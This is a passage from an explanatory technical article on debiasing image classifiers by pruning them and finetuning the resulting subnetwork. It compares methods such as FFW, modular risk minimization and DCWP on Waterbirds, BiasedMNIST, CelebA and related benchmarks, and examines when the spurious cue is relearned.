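# Fine-tuning a debiased subnetwork on a small balanced or bias-conflicting dataset: when accuracy recovers and when the bias returns

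## Biased networks, pruning masks and finetuning data

A neural network trained to classify inputs learns to use whatever predicts the label, even if it is irrelevant to the task. If most photographs of cows show grass, the network treats grass as evidence for "cow". A *spurious correlation*, or *bias*, is a link between such a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A network that relies on the cue fails on inputs where the link does not hold.

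One remedy is to prune a network that has already learned the bias, deleting some of its weights or neurons so that the remainder relies less on the cue. Pruning is usually followed by a little *finetuning*, which is further training of weights that have already been trained. Finetuning can recover accuracy lost in pruning, but it can also teach the network to rely on the cue again.

### How training finds the background

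Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The task is to classify the bird, and the background is the spurious cue.

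An image is *bias-aligned* if the cue points to its correct label, like a gull over the ocean, and *bias-conflicting* if the cue points to a wrong one, like a gull in a bamboo forest. A *group* is all the examples with the same combination of label and cue, so Waterbirds has four. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the group sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057. Going by the description by Sagawa and colleagues, these are landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, respectively. A *group label* records which group an example belongs to. Group labels are hard to obtain because somebody has to know what the cue is before anyone can annotate it, yet all but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut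 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need them.

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over the training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 240 are bias-conflicting. A network can remove most of the loss by using the background alone, and a large network can memorize the 240 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, was 60.0%.

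The network also learns the cue first. After one pass through the data, the same kind of network averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% on its worst group. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found the same order on other datasets. The training loss on bias-aligned examples fell quickly to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it fell.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlated cue hurts a network only if it is easier to learn than the target. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched 99% of the time, then tested on images in which the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41% when trained on unbiased data. When the network had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the possible cue, it scored 99.97%, compared with 100.0%.

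The problem also occurs outside image tasks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same definition of groups to AI agents. The agents saw a formatting cue mostly on factual questions that called for web search. When the cue then appeared on a mathematics question that called for code, they used the search tool.

### Benchmarks and yardsticks

Seven datasets carry most of the evidence on pruning and finetuning.

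- BiasedMNIST, from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), shows handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one preferred colour for each digit.
- Colored MNIST puts the colour on the digit itself. The version in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) has ten colours and between 0.5% and 5% bias-conflicting images.
- Corrupted-CIFAR10 pairs each of ten object classes, such as planes or frogs, with its own kind of image damage, such as frost or blur.
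- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the cue is gender.
- Waterbirds is the bird dataset above.
- ISIC holds photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch on the skin and no malignant case does.
- CivilComments holds online comments, toxic or not, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

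The *alignment rate* ρ is the share of bias-aligned examples in a dataset. In an *unbiased set*, the cue carries no information about the label. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this requires ρ = 1/C for C classes, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. Some papers instead report the share of bias-conflicting examples. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) call this the "bias ratio" in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, so their 1% is ρ = 0.99.

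ρ describes the bias in CelebA poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues report that non-blond women make up 44% of the data, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%, so the aligned groups (blond women and non-blond men) add up to only 55%. The bias is within the blond class, where about 14 in 15 people are women, and worst-group accuracy shows it far better than any overall rate.

*Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set in which cue and label are unrelated. Nam and colleagues build such a set with equal numbers of every combination of label and cue. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), however, calls a test set unbiased when half of its examples are aligned and half are conflicting or, for other datasets, when all are conflicting. On a ten-class problem, a network that uses only colour would score 50% on the half-and-half set, 0% on the conflicting set and 10% on a set with ρ =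 0.1.

Two more mismatches make results hard to compare across studies, so gains are best compared within one study. On CivilComments, De Moura Matos and colleagues use four groups (toxic or not, any sensitive mention or none), while Kirichenko and colleagues take the worst of 16 overlapping groups. The ERM baseline also varies, with a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.0% in the fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues and 74.9% in that of Kirichenko and colleagues.

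### From a dense network to a finetuned subnetwork

The procedure begins with ERM on the biased data, which yields a dense network, meaning one with all its weights in place.

The next step is to learn a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights or neurons to remove and which to keep. The kept part is the *subnetwork*. The methods freeze the dense network's weights and attach a trainable score to each weight or neuron. A squashing function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the weight or neuron stays if that number exceeds one half. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so the methods use an approximate one during training. Scoring whole neurons or filters requires very few scores. De Moura Matos and colleagues train only 240 for their BiasedMNIST network, which has 531,210 weights. Park and colleagues score every weight separately, so their method can remove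 individual weights.

The loss used to train the scores determines what the mask removes. If that loss rewards only accuracy on biased data and a small number of surviving weights, it does not favor masks that drop the cue, because the cue is useful on biased data. Each pruning method therefore adds extra loss terms and special data at this stage.

After pruning, one can finetune all the surviving weights, retrain only the final linear classifier and leave every earlier layer fixed (*last-layer retraining*), or use the subnetwork as it is. The mask stays fixed in the first two cases, so deleted weights do not come back. But the photograph still shows the background, and the surviving weights may be able to compute "water" by another route. Finetuning all of them gives the network the most room both to improve how it recognizes the bird and to rebuild the background cue. Last-layer retraining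 can only strengthen or weaken the influence of existing features. Stopping after pruning rules out relearning the cue but does not recover any accuracy lost to pruning.

### What goes into the finetuning set

A *group-balanced set* contains equally many examples from every group, so the background does not predict the bird's class. It is the cleanest choice, but it requires group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues build theirs by keeping all of the smallest group and cutting the others down to its size. The smallest group therefore limits the size of the set, and the Waterbirds training set would yield 4 × 56 = 224 images. They instead use held-out validation data, which in Waterbirds already has land and water backgrounds balanced within each class, but few practitioners will have such a set.

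Other methods concentrate on bias-conflicting examples. Without group labels, they substitute *hard cases*, the examples that a first, biased network gets wrong. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) cite work by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues that finetunes only on hard cases. Bias-conflicting examples can be scarce. The most biased Colored MNIST training set of Park and colleagues has 249 among 55,000 images, about 25 per digit. A network that fits its training data perfectly also gets none of it wrong, so these methods often need an earlier snapshot of the network to find hard cases.

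A *class-balanced set* contains equally many examples of every class, so building one requires only class labels. However, the cue can still predict the class. In a random sample of equal numbers of blond and non-blond people from CelebA, women would make up about 93% of the blond people and 52% of the non-blond people, so gender would still predict hair colour. Le and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing examples from clusters in the network's internal representations, hoping that the clusters follow the cue.

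The last option keeps the original biased data and changes the loss. A *reweighted loss* counts examples from rare groups more heavily, usually in inverse proportion to group size, so that the weighted data behave like an unbiased set. This requires knowing or guessing the groups, but it doesn't require new data. Its weakness is memorization, because a network that already fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained directly for the lowest worst-group loss. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ERM, but it rose to 86.7% when they added a strong penalty on large weights to stop the network from fitting every example.

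Studies differ in which of these sets they use, so the claim that finetuning helped can mean quite different things from one study to another.

### An illustration with two features

The numbers in this illustration are calculated, not taken from an experiment. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two features also take the values +1 and −1, and are independent of each other given the label. The core feature, say the shape of the bird, matches the label 90% of the time. The cue, the background, matches it 95% of the time.

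The best linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features. Because the features are independent given the label, the log-odds of the label are a sum with one term per feature, and the right weight for a feature that is correct with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The weights are therefore ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the core feature and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for the cue.

The classifier always follows the cue, because the cue's weight (2.94) is larger than the core feature's (2.20) and the weights matter only when the two disagree. It scores 95% on data like its training data and 50% on an unbiased test set, although it contains a core feature that would give 90% accuracy on either.

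Keeping both features and refitting only their weights on new data is a small example of last-layer retraining. The core feature still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every set, so its weight stays at 2.20.

| Finetuning set | Cue is right | Cue's weight | Accuracy on bias-aligned examples | Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As biased as before | 95% | 2.94 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
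| Less biased | 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bias-conflicting only | 0% | negative, without limit | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The 80% row is encouraging because the finetuning set does not have to be perfectly balanced here. The cue only has to be less reliable than the core feature. But the cue still affects the classifier, which is 97% confident when the two features agree and 69% confident when they disagree. In a real network, the core evidence is weaker in some images than in others, and a leftover cue weight of 1.39 could change the prediction where that evidence is weak.

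In the bottom row, the set contains only bias-conflicting examples, so the cue is always wrong and its opposite is always right. Training keeps pushing the cue's weight further below zero until something stops it, such as a penalty on large weights or the end of the run. The classifier learns the reverse shortcut, "water means landbird", and gets every bias-conflicting example right and every bias-aligned one wrong. Reweighting too heavily toward bias-conflicting examples can do the same. Once the cue is right in less than 10% of the weighted data, its negative weight outweighs the core feature.

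The weights change with ten classes. Suppose there are ten digits and ten colours, and the mismatched colours and the core feature's errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. The colour's weight in favour of the class it points to, over any other class, is then ln(9ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is zero at ρ = 0.1. A half-and-half mix of aligned and conflicting images, which is neutral with two classes, still gives the colour a weight of 2.20. The core feature's weight is now 4.39, so it outweighs the colour, but the mix is still biased towards colour.

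The reverse shortcut, however, becomes much milder. Learning that a red digit is never a 3 still leaves nine candidates, and the network needs the shape to choose among them. A classifier refitted only on bias-conflicting images misclassifies the aligned ones, which are a tenth of an unbiased test set, and scores about 81% overall, compared with 50% in the two-class case. A test set containing only conflicting images would not reveal these errors.

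### Three outcomes behind one number

A network that scores 50% on an unbiased two-class test after pruning and finetuning could have reached that score in three different ways, each of which needs a different repair.

Pruning may never have removed the bias. Le and colleagues saw this on CelebA when they trained the mask with a plain classification loss and a penalty on surviving weights, then finetuned on their class-balanced subset. Average accuracy was 91.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.8%, no better than before pruning. Finetuning on data of this quality did not correct a mask that had kept the biased cue, so a different mask would be worth trying.

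Alternatively, pruning may have removed the bias and finetuning brought it back. In a variant of the illustration, the background reaches the classifier through two identical features, which split the cue's weight at 1.47 each. A mask deletes one of them, so the core feature, at 2.20, outweighs the remaining copy, and unbiased accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Finetuning on the original biased data then raises the remaining copy's weight to 2.94, and accuracy drops back to 50%. Testing the subnetwork both before and after finetuning would distinguish this case from the previous one, which testing only the final network cannot do.

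The third possibility is that the useful features were missing from the start, so neither pruning nor training a new last layer can recover them. De Moura Matos and colleagues' results on BiasedMNIST with ρ = 0.999 may be an example. Their dense network scored 10.0% on the unbiased test, their subnetwork 15.7%, and the same subnetwork after finetuning 60.5%. The dense network's score is weak evidence, because the two-feature classifier also scores at chance even though it contains a good core feature. A rival method that used unbiased data to choose its mask reached only 19.9%, which is stronger evidence. It is still indirect, because a mask can delete features but cannot strengthen a weak one.

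A more direct check is to train a new linear classifier on the network's features with group-balanced data, or to remove the cue from the test images. Kirichenko and colleagues did both. A network trained only on bias-aligned Waterbirds images got 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds. It started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which may account for much of that ability. They also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder feature was mostly recoverable, even from networks with 0% worst-group accuracy. The exception was when digits were paired with photographs of cars and trucks and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training.

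## Using unbiased data to choose the mask: modular risk minimization and FFW

Finetuning uses unbiased data to update a network's weights. Two earlier studies used such data only to choose the mask, which determines which weights to delete. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, then retrained the remaining weights on biased data. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, left the remaining weights unchanged. If a good mask is enough to stop a network from relying on the spurious cue, the retrained network in the 2021 study should stay unbiased even though its weights were fitted only to biased data.

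### Modular risk minimization

Zhang and colleagues start from a linear example in which the label and all the features are binary. The cue takes up many input coordinates, much as a background takes up many pixels, and an ordinary linear classifier tends to rely on it. A sparse classifier with nonzero weights only on the right coordinates does about as well on data like the training set, and better on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Their method tries to find which weights to keep in a deep network.

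*Modular risk minimization* trains the full network, then searches for a mask that keeps accuracy high while retaining few weights. It then resets the retained weights to their initial values and retrains them. The reset comes from the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that would have trained well on its own from the same initial weights. Zhang and colleagues propose a version for biased data, in which some subnetwork, trained on its own, does better than the full network when the cue no longer predicts the label.

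The mask search uses the Gumbel-sigmoid trick. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) explain it in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, where they use it for a related method. In the mask search, each weight has a trainable score that sets the weight's probability of staying in the network. Each training step draws a random mask from these probabilities, using a form of noise that lets gradients reach the probabilities.

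The mask depends on the data used to search for it. In the version that Zhang and colleagues call "Oracle", the search uses extra information about the test domain, where the training link between cue and label no longer holds. A later pruning paper, *SFP* (2023), describes the search as guided by "fully exposed out-domain data". The retraining that follows uses the biased training set, so the unbiased data affect the final network only through the zeros and ones of the mask.

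Zhang and colleagues tested whether a biased network contains a usable subnetwork. They built FullColoredMNIST, a ten-class set of coloured digits, and trained a network on it with ERM. They then searched for a subnetwork that recognizes the digit, using data with the same distribution as the test domain. They found one, and their abstract states more broadly that the full network contains a subnetwork "that can achieve better OOD performance" (OOD, out-of-distribution, here means data where the cue no longer holds). They also varied the relationship between colour and digit, and concluded that the learned structure did not depend on it.

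This is evidence that structure matters, because a network with the right connections learned something different from the same biased examples. The subnetwork did better than the full network, but it could have beaten a heavily biased network while still relying on colour a good deal. It also kept its original starting weights, whose importance Zhang and colleagues examined in a separate ablation. The result therefore applies to the mask and initialization together, and the mask might protect less against bias if applied to other weights.

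The method also works less well without clean data. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* states that a mask chosen after biased training "can discard invariant features misled by the undetected spurious features". Ashok and colleagues tested a related method that learns a mask during training, using penalties that favour specialized and reused features and no data from the test domain. On a version of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time, the mask raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.23% to 38.20%. Replacing ERM with invariant risk minimization, a loss that favours predictors that work across several training environments, gave 67.69% without a mask and 71.88% with one. Changing the loss therefore added about 32 points, while the mask added three or four. These results are preliminary and the method differs from that of Zhang and colleagues,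 but they give little reason to expect much from a mask learned from biased data alone.

Using unbiased data to choose the mask does not help if the full network never learned the useful feature. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that subnetworks did no better than random when the spurious cue predicted the training label perfectly.

### How FFW chooses weights

FFW, short for "Finding Fantastic Weights", drops the retraining step. Nahon and colleagues ask whether a network trained normally on biased data already contains an unbiased classifier that works without retraining. They think earlier work does not settle this, because a structure that avoids the cue when trained from initialization might not exist in already trained weights.

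FFW gives each weight w in the encoder (all the layers before the final classifier) a trainable gate m. The network uses a modified weight ŵ in place of w:

- if m is positive, ŵ = w;
- if m is zero or negative, ŵ = w · 2σ(m/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and τ is a *temperature*.

A gate at zero multiplies the weight by 2σ(0) = 1, so a network with all its gates at zero behaves exactly like the original. If training pushes one gate to −0.5, the weight shrinks to about 76% of its value at temperature τ = 1, 24% at τ = 0.25, and less than 0.1% at τ = 1/16. Lowering the temperature gradually turns a soft reduction into a near-deletion, and training can adjust the other gates along the way. A structured variant applies the same formula to the output of a whole neuron.

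Training the gates requires a signal that indicates which weights carry the cue. FFW gets this signal from an auxiliary classifier, the *bias head*, which is attached to the encoder's output alongside the ordinary classifier and has the same number of parameters. The bias head is trained to predict the cue, such as the background colour. Its training loss does not update the encoder, so it can only use information already present in the encoder's output.

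The gates minimize

J = L(y, ŷ) + γ · I(b, b̂).

Here L is the usual classification loss on the label, and I(b, b̂) is the mutual information between the true cue b and the bias head's prediction b̂, estimated on each batch. The constant γ weights the mutual information term, which is zero when the prediction is unrelated to the cue. Nahon and colleagues prefer minimizing mutual information to maximizing the bias head's error, because maximizing the error may not remove any information about the cue. For example, if there are two colours and the head always predicts the wrong one, its output still determines the correct colour.

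Training alternates between the bias head and the gates until performance on a validation set levels off. The temperature τ then halves and the process repeats, until the network performs the same as it would with τ = 0. These steps use an unbiased training set with cue labels, but the network's weights are learned only from the biased set.

The trade-off between the two terms does not need precise tuning on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99. Digit accuracy stays between 97.5% and 98.2% for γ from 2 to 20. It drops to 93.68% at γ = 50 and to 23.31% at γ = 200, where the gates remove information about the digit along with the colour. Nahon and colleagues use γ = 10 in all their other experiments.

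Removing a cue can also reduce accuracy because the task depends on it. In their theoretical model, the error from losing the cue is K(1 − φ), where φ is how much the network relies on the cue and K is how much the task depends on it. If K is large, as it would be if some digits could not be told apart without colour, a fully debiased network (φ = 0) does worse than a biased one, whichever mask is chosen.

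### BiasedMNIST and the number of exceptions

The BiasedMNIST results show how well a frozen subnetwork can do and where it fails. The accuracies are unbiased accuracies, and chance accuracy for the bias head is 10%.

| ρ | Bias-conflicting images in 60,000 | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, FFW subnetwork | Colour read from full network | Colour read from subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
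| 0.99 | 600 | 88.46% | 97.79% | 98.45% | 15.74% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 74.23% | 97.30% | 99.75% | 17.14% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 46.04% | 89.36% | 99.96% | 27.84% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 10.02% | 22.29% | 100.0% | 23.13% |

The gain is 23 points at ρ = 0.995 and 43 points at ρ = 0.997, without any change to the surviving weights. The full network clearly contained much more information about digits than its predictions reflected.

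Deleting weights is not enough to remove colour information. At ρ = 0.99, FFW removes about 47% of the weights. When Nahon and colleagues removed the smallest 50% of weights instead, digit accuracy was 88.06% and the bias head still predicted the colour with 99.04% accuracy. When they removed 90%, digit accuracy fell to 31.14%, while colour accuracy was still 98.30%. Ordinary pruning removed digit information before colour information, so the benefit of FFW comes from the unbiased data and the loss used to choose which weights to remove.

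The number of exceptions explains the abrupt collapse at ρ = 0.999 better than the strength of the correlation does. Between ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.999, the number of exceptions drops from 600 to 60, or about six per digit. The mutual information between cue and label, calculated with Nahon and colleagues' formula, rises only from 3.21 to 3.31 bits, where the maximum for ten classes and ten colours is 3.32. By this measure, the two datasets are almost equally biased. Nahon and colleagues also attribute the collapse to the scarcity of exceptions, which kept the original network from learning the digits.

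De Moura Matos and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a well-performing unbiased subnetwork may not exist at this level of bias. That seems likely for these weights, although a failed search cannot prove it. But in the comparison by Nahon and colleagues, bias-contrastive and bias-balanced learning, which trains the weights themselves, reached 94.0% at ρ = 0.999. The training images therefore contained enough information to learn the digits, even though ordinary training had not extracted it.

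### How long the original network trained

The same problem appears when training stops too early. Nahon and colleagues trained networks on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99 for different lengths of time and extracted a subnetwork from each. After one pass through the data, the full network scored 9.96% and its subnetwork 12.42%, both close to guessing, but the bias head predicted the colour perfectly after a sixtieth of a pass.

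After ten passes, the full network scored only 16.68%, but its subnetwork scored 46.39%. After 40 passes, the full network scored 89.34% and the subnetwork 97.96%. The subnetwork's ten-pass score varied widely (a spread of 18.70 points over three runs), but it suggests that a network learns digit features well before it uses them in its predictions.

The length of the original training run therefore matters for finetuning, as does the mask. An early snapshot can help find hard cases but would be a poor source of a subnetwork. More training might also have helped at ρ = 0.999, but the experiment did not test this.

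### Other datasets and the size of the unbiased sets

FFW's unbiased sets vary greatly in size. The largest is for BiasedMNIST, where Nahon and colleagues generated a second set of 60,000 images with background colours unrelated to the digit and used 60% of it, or 36,000 images, to train the gates.

| Dataset | Unbiased images for the mask | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, FFW subnetwork | Cue read from full network | Cue read from subnetwork | Weights removed |
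|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 437 | 80.42% | 87.08% | 72.22% | 50.00% | 49.11% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.995 | 6,000 | 20.50% | 51.57% | 89.67% | 10.03% | 6.93% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.95 | 6,000 | 43.03% | 61.48% | 79.22% | 10.47% | 5.32% |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 6,000 | 58.9% | 36.37% | 96.38% (left), 64.7% (right) | 20.27% (left), 16.55% (right) | 16.95% |

CelebA is the most interesting case in practice because 437 images are few enough to label by hand. Using them to choose which of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights to keep raised accuracy by almost seven points. Nahon and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for CelebA, so the result does not show how accurately the network classified blond men.

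On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at the strongest bias (ρ = 0.995), the subnetwork more than doubled the full network's accuracy, and FFW beat the best competing method by about 17 points. At the three weaker levels of bias, uLA, which trains its weights, did better than FFW, reaching 74.49% against 61.48% at ρ = 0.95. Frozen weights seem to limit FFW's accuracy, which becomes apparent once there are enough exceptions to the bias for other methods to learn from. The subnetwork needed very little pruning. Nahon and colleagues found that the deleted weights were concentrated in the first few layers, perhaps because the image damage is a simple filter over the picture. On CelebA, the deletions were spread over all layers.

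Multi-Color MNIST has two colour cues. The left one matches the digit 99% of the time and the right one 95% of the time. The full network scored 100% when both colours matched the digit and 7.68% when neither did. The FFW subnetwork scored 34.57% and 35.85% on the same two groups. Its accuracy is nearly the same for every combination of colours, and on the hardest group it is about 12 points above the best competitor's, but its average is 22 points below the full network's.

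A network that is wrong about two times in three is of little use as a finished classifier, but it could be a valuable starting point for finetuning, because little of the cue is left and there is a lot of accuracy to regain. Nahon and colleagues do not finetune the network after choosing the mask, so their experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy finetuning could recover.

The comparisons also omit an obvious baseline, a network whose weights are trained directly on the same unbiased images. With 36,000 clean digits, such a network would probably do very well, as Nam and colleagues' network did when trained on unbiased coloured digits. FFW is therefore more convincing as a demonstration of what a biased network contains than as the best use of a large clean set. FFW could compare better with only 437 images, because a network with millions of trainable weights can easily memorize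 so few.

### Can the pruned network learn the bias again?

In the abstract of *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon and colleagues go further than these results, writing that "such specific architecture is incapable of learning a specific bias". If this were true, one could finetune the subnetwork on any data, however biased, without it relearning the bias.

The experiments do not test this, because Nahon and colleagues report no run in which they retrained the subnetwork on biased data. The bias head measures what a small classifier can read from the encoder's output while the encoder's weights stay fixed, and learning a bias means changing those weights. A low score for the bias head shows that little colour information gets through with the current weights, but a lot might get through if the weights had other values.

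There is also good reason to think that the subnetworks could still learn the colour cue. A network needs very little capacity to tell ten background colours apart, since the average red, green and blue values of the image nearly determine the colour. The BiasedMNIST subnetwork keeps more than half of its weights, and the Corrupted-CIFAR10 subnetworks keep over 93%. To make the cue unlearnable, a mask would have to cut every path from the input colours to the output while leaving the network able to recognise digits drawn on those colours. In the two-feature illustration, one surviving copy of the background feature was enough to restore the bias completely.

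The bias head is an imperfect measure even of the frozen features. It scores 15.74% on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99, above the 10% expected from guessing, so the features retain some colour information that finetuning could amplify. The head also learns alongside gates that are trained against it. A new head trained after the gates had settled might recover more colour information, and so might a larger one.

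The CelebA figures may also reflect a head that failed to learn. The head scores exactly 50.00% on both the pruned hair-colour network and an unpruned network trained to detect glasses. A head that gives the same answer for every face would get the same score on a balanced set. Nahon and colleagues take the glasses result as a sign that the glasses network ignores gender, but it would be surprising if a network pretrained on ImageNet had features that revealed nothing about gender in a photograph of a face.

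Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the claim because they retrained on biased data. Their result supports a weaker version, that the right structure makes a network less likely to learn the cue. The result does not carry over directly to FFW, whose masks come from a different search and belong to weights that are already trained. Finetuning would continue from those weights, while modular risk minimization retrains from the initial weights.

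No one has yet trained the surviving weights of an FFW subnetwork on the original biased data while tracking unbiased accuracy and the readability of the cue. Training a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each layer the same way would show how much of any protection comes from which weights are kept and how much from having fewer of them. Until these experiments are run, it is safest to assume that an FFW subnetwork can relearn the cue and that the finetuning data still have to be chosen with care.

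## Finetuning on mined bias-conflicting examples: DCWP

Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), Park and colleagues' method, finetunes its subnetwork after pruning and needs neither group labels nor an unbiased set. It *mines* the biased training set for likely bias-conflicting examples and gives them extra weight, both when it learns the mask and when it finetunes. Park and colleagues also finetuned a pruned network with an ordinary loss and unpruned networks with the reweighted loss, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the mask.

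### Mining with a deliberately biased network

DCWP first trains an auxiliary network to be as biased as possible. Its loss is *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE),

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times p^q. An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient Debiasing with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), sets q to 0.7. An example that the network already gets right with 90% probability then keeps 93% of its usual effect on the weights, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. Training concentrates on the easy examples, which in biased data are mostly bias-aligned. DCWP then treats every training example that the auxiliary network misclassifies as bias-conflicting.

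There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified model of a wide two-class network. For an initial period, the loss computed from the network's average output is below ln 2 on every bias-aligned example and above ln 2 on every bias-conflicting one. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to a probability of 50% for the correct label, so a higher loss means a wrong prediction. The result requires that

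β_s(2ρ − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

The initial period ends as training continues. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to detect bias-conflicting images in Corrupted-CIFAR10 at successive stages of training. Precision dropped sharply in later epochs, as the network learned to recognize the objects and the bias-conflicting images stopped standing out.

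### Why biased data favour a biased mask

Park and colleagues use a linear example to explain why the mask search needs the mined examples. The label is +1 or −1. One *invariant* feature always equals the label, and each of D spurious features equals the label with probability p, independently of the others. A pretrained classifier has one weight per feature, and α_i is the ratio of spurious weight i to the invariant weight. A random mask keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and spurious weight i with probability π_i.

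Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the training error:

error ≤ 2 exp(−2(π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i)² / (1 + 4 Σ α_i²)).

On unbiased test data, p is 0.5 and the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the spurious weights drop out of the numerator:

error ≤ 2 exp(−2π_inv² / (1 + 4 Σ α_i²)).

At p = 0.95, the factor is 0.9. Raising the probability of keeping a spurious weight increases the bracketed term and lowers the training bound, but doesn't change the test bound. A search that minimized the training bound would therefore keep every spurious weight.

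Theorem 2 changes the training data. A share φ of the spurious values now comes from a distribution in which the spurious features always point to the wrong label, and the rest comes from the original data. Each spurious feature is then right with probability p(1 − φ), and the factor becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1. It reaches zero at

φ = 1 − 1/(2p),

which is about 0.474 at p = 0.95. At that point the spurious features are right half the time, and the training bound equals the test bound.

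The numbers below come from the two theorems, with p = 0.95, 15 spurious features, α_i = 1 and an invariant weight that the mask always keeps. These values resemble those in a simulation by Park and colleagues, which also used 15 spurious features and in which the average weight ratio rose to about 1 as p approached 1.

| Mixture weight φ | Each spurious feature is right | Factor | Training bound, spurious weights kept | Training bound, spurious weights deleted |
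|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.9 | 0.002 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 0.425 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| 0.474 | 50% | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

Keeping the spurious weights greatly improves the bound in the original data but makes no difference in the balanced mixture. With the mixture, even a small penalty on surviving weights would therefore remove the spurious ones.

The table's upper bound of 1.94 on an error rate is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. The mask that keeps only the invariant weight has an actual error of zero on both biased and unbiased data, because the invariant feature always equals the label. A search that minimized the true error plus a penalty on surviving weights would choose that mask. The theorems therefore do not prove that a search on biased data must keep the cue.

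Training still somewhat favors keeping the invariant weight while the masks are random. DCWP initially gives each weight about an 82% chance of being kept, so in this example 18% of the first masks would lack the invariant weight. With those masks, the classifier can only use the spurious features, and it does well on biased data if enough of them remain.

Longer pretraining would help in principle. Park and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, each spurious weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 at p = 0.95, while the invariant weight keeps growing, so the spurious weights eventually become negligible by comparison. But the invariant weight grows only logarithmically, and when p is close to 1 the ratio of spurious to invariant weight falls too slowly to matter in a training run of realistic length.

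In the experiments, too, biased data alone were not enough. Park and colleagues reran modular risk minimization on Colored MNIST using only the biased training set. Its unbiased accuracy was 60.98% with 0.5% bias-conflicting images and 80.42% with 1%, compared with 62.36% and 81.73% for ERM. With 2% and 5%, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy. These results do not show that the mask was at fault, because modular risk minimization also retrains its subnetwork on the biased data.

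### Mask learning and finetuning

DCWP uses nearly the same loss for both stages. Its main part is a reweighted cross-entropy,

λ_up × (average loss on mined examples) + (average loss on all other examples).

During mask learning, a penalty on the size of the scores is meant to make the mask sparse. As written, the penalty pulls each score towards zero, where the weight has a 50% chance of being kept, so only the rest of the loss can push a score below zero and delete the weight.

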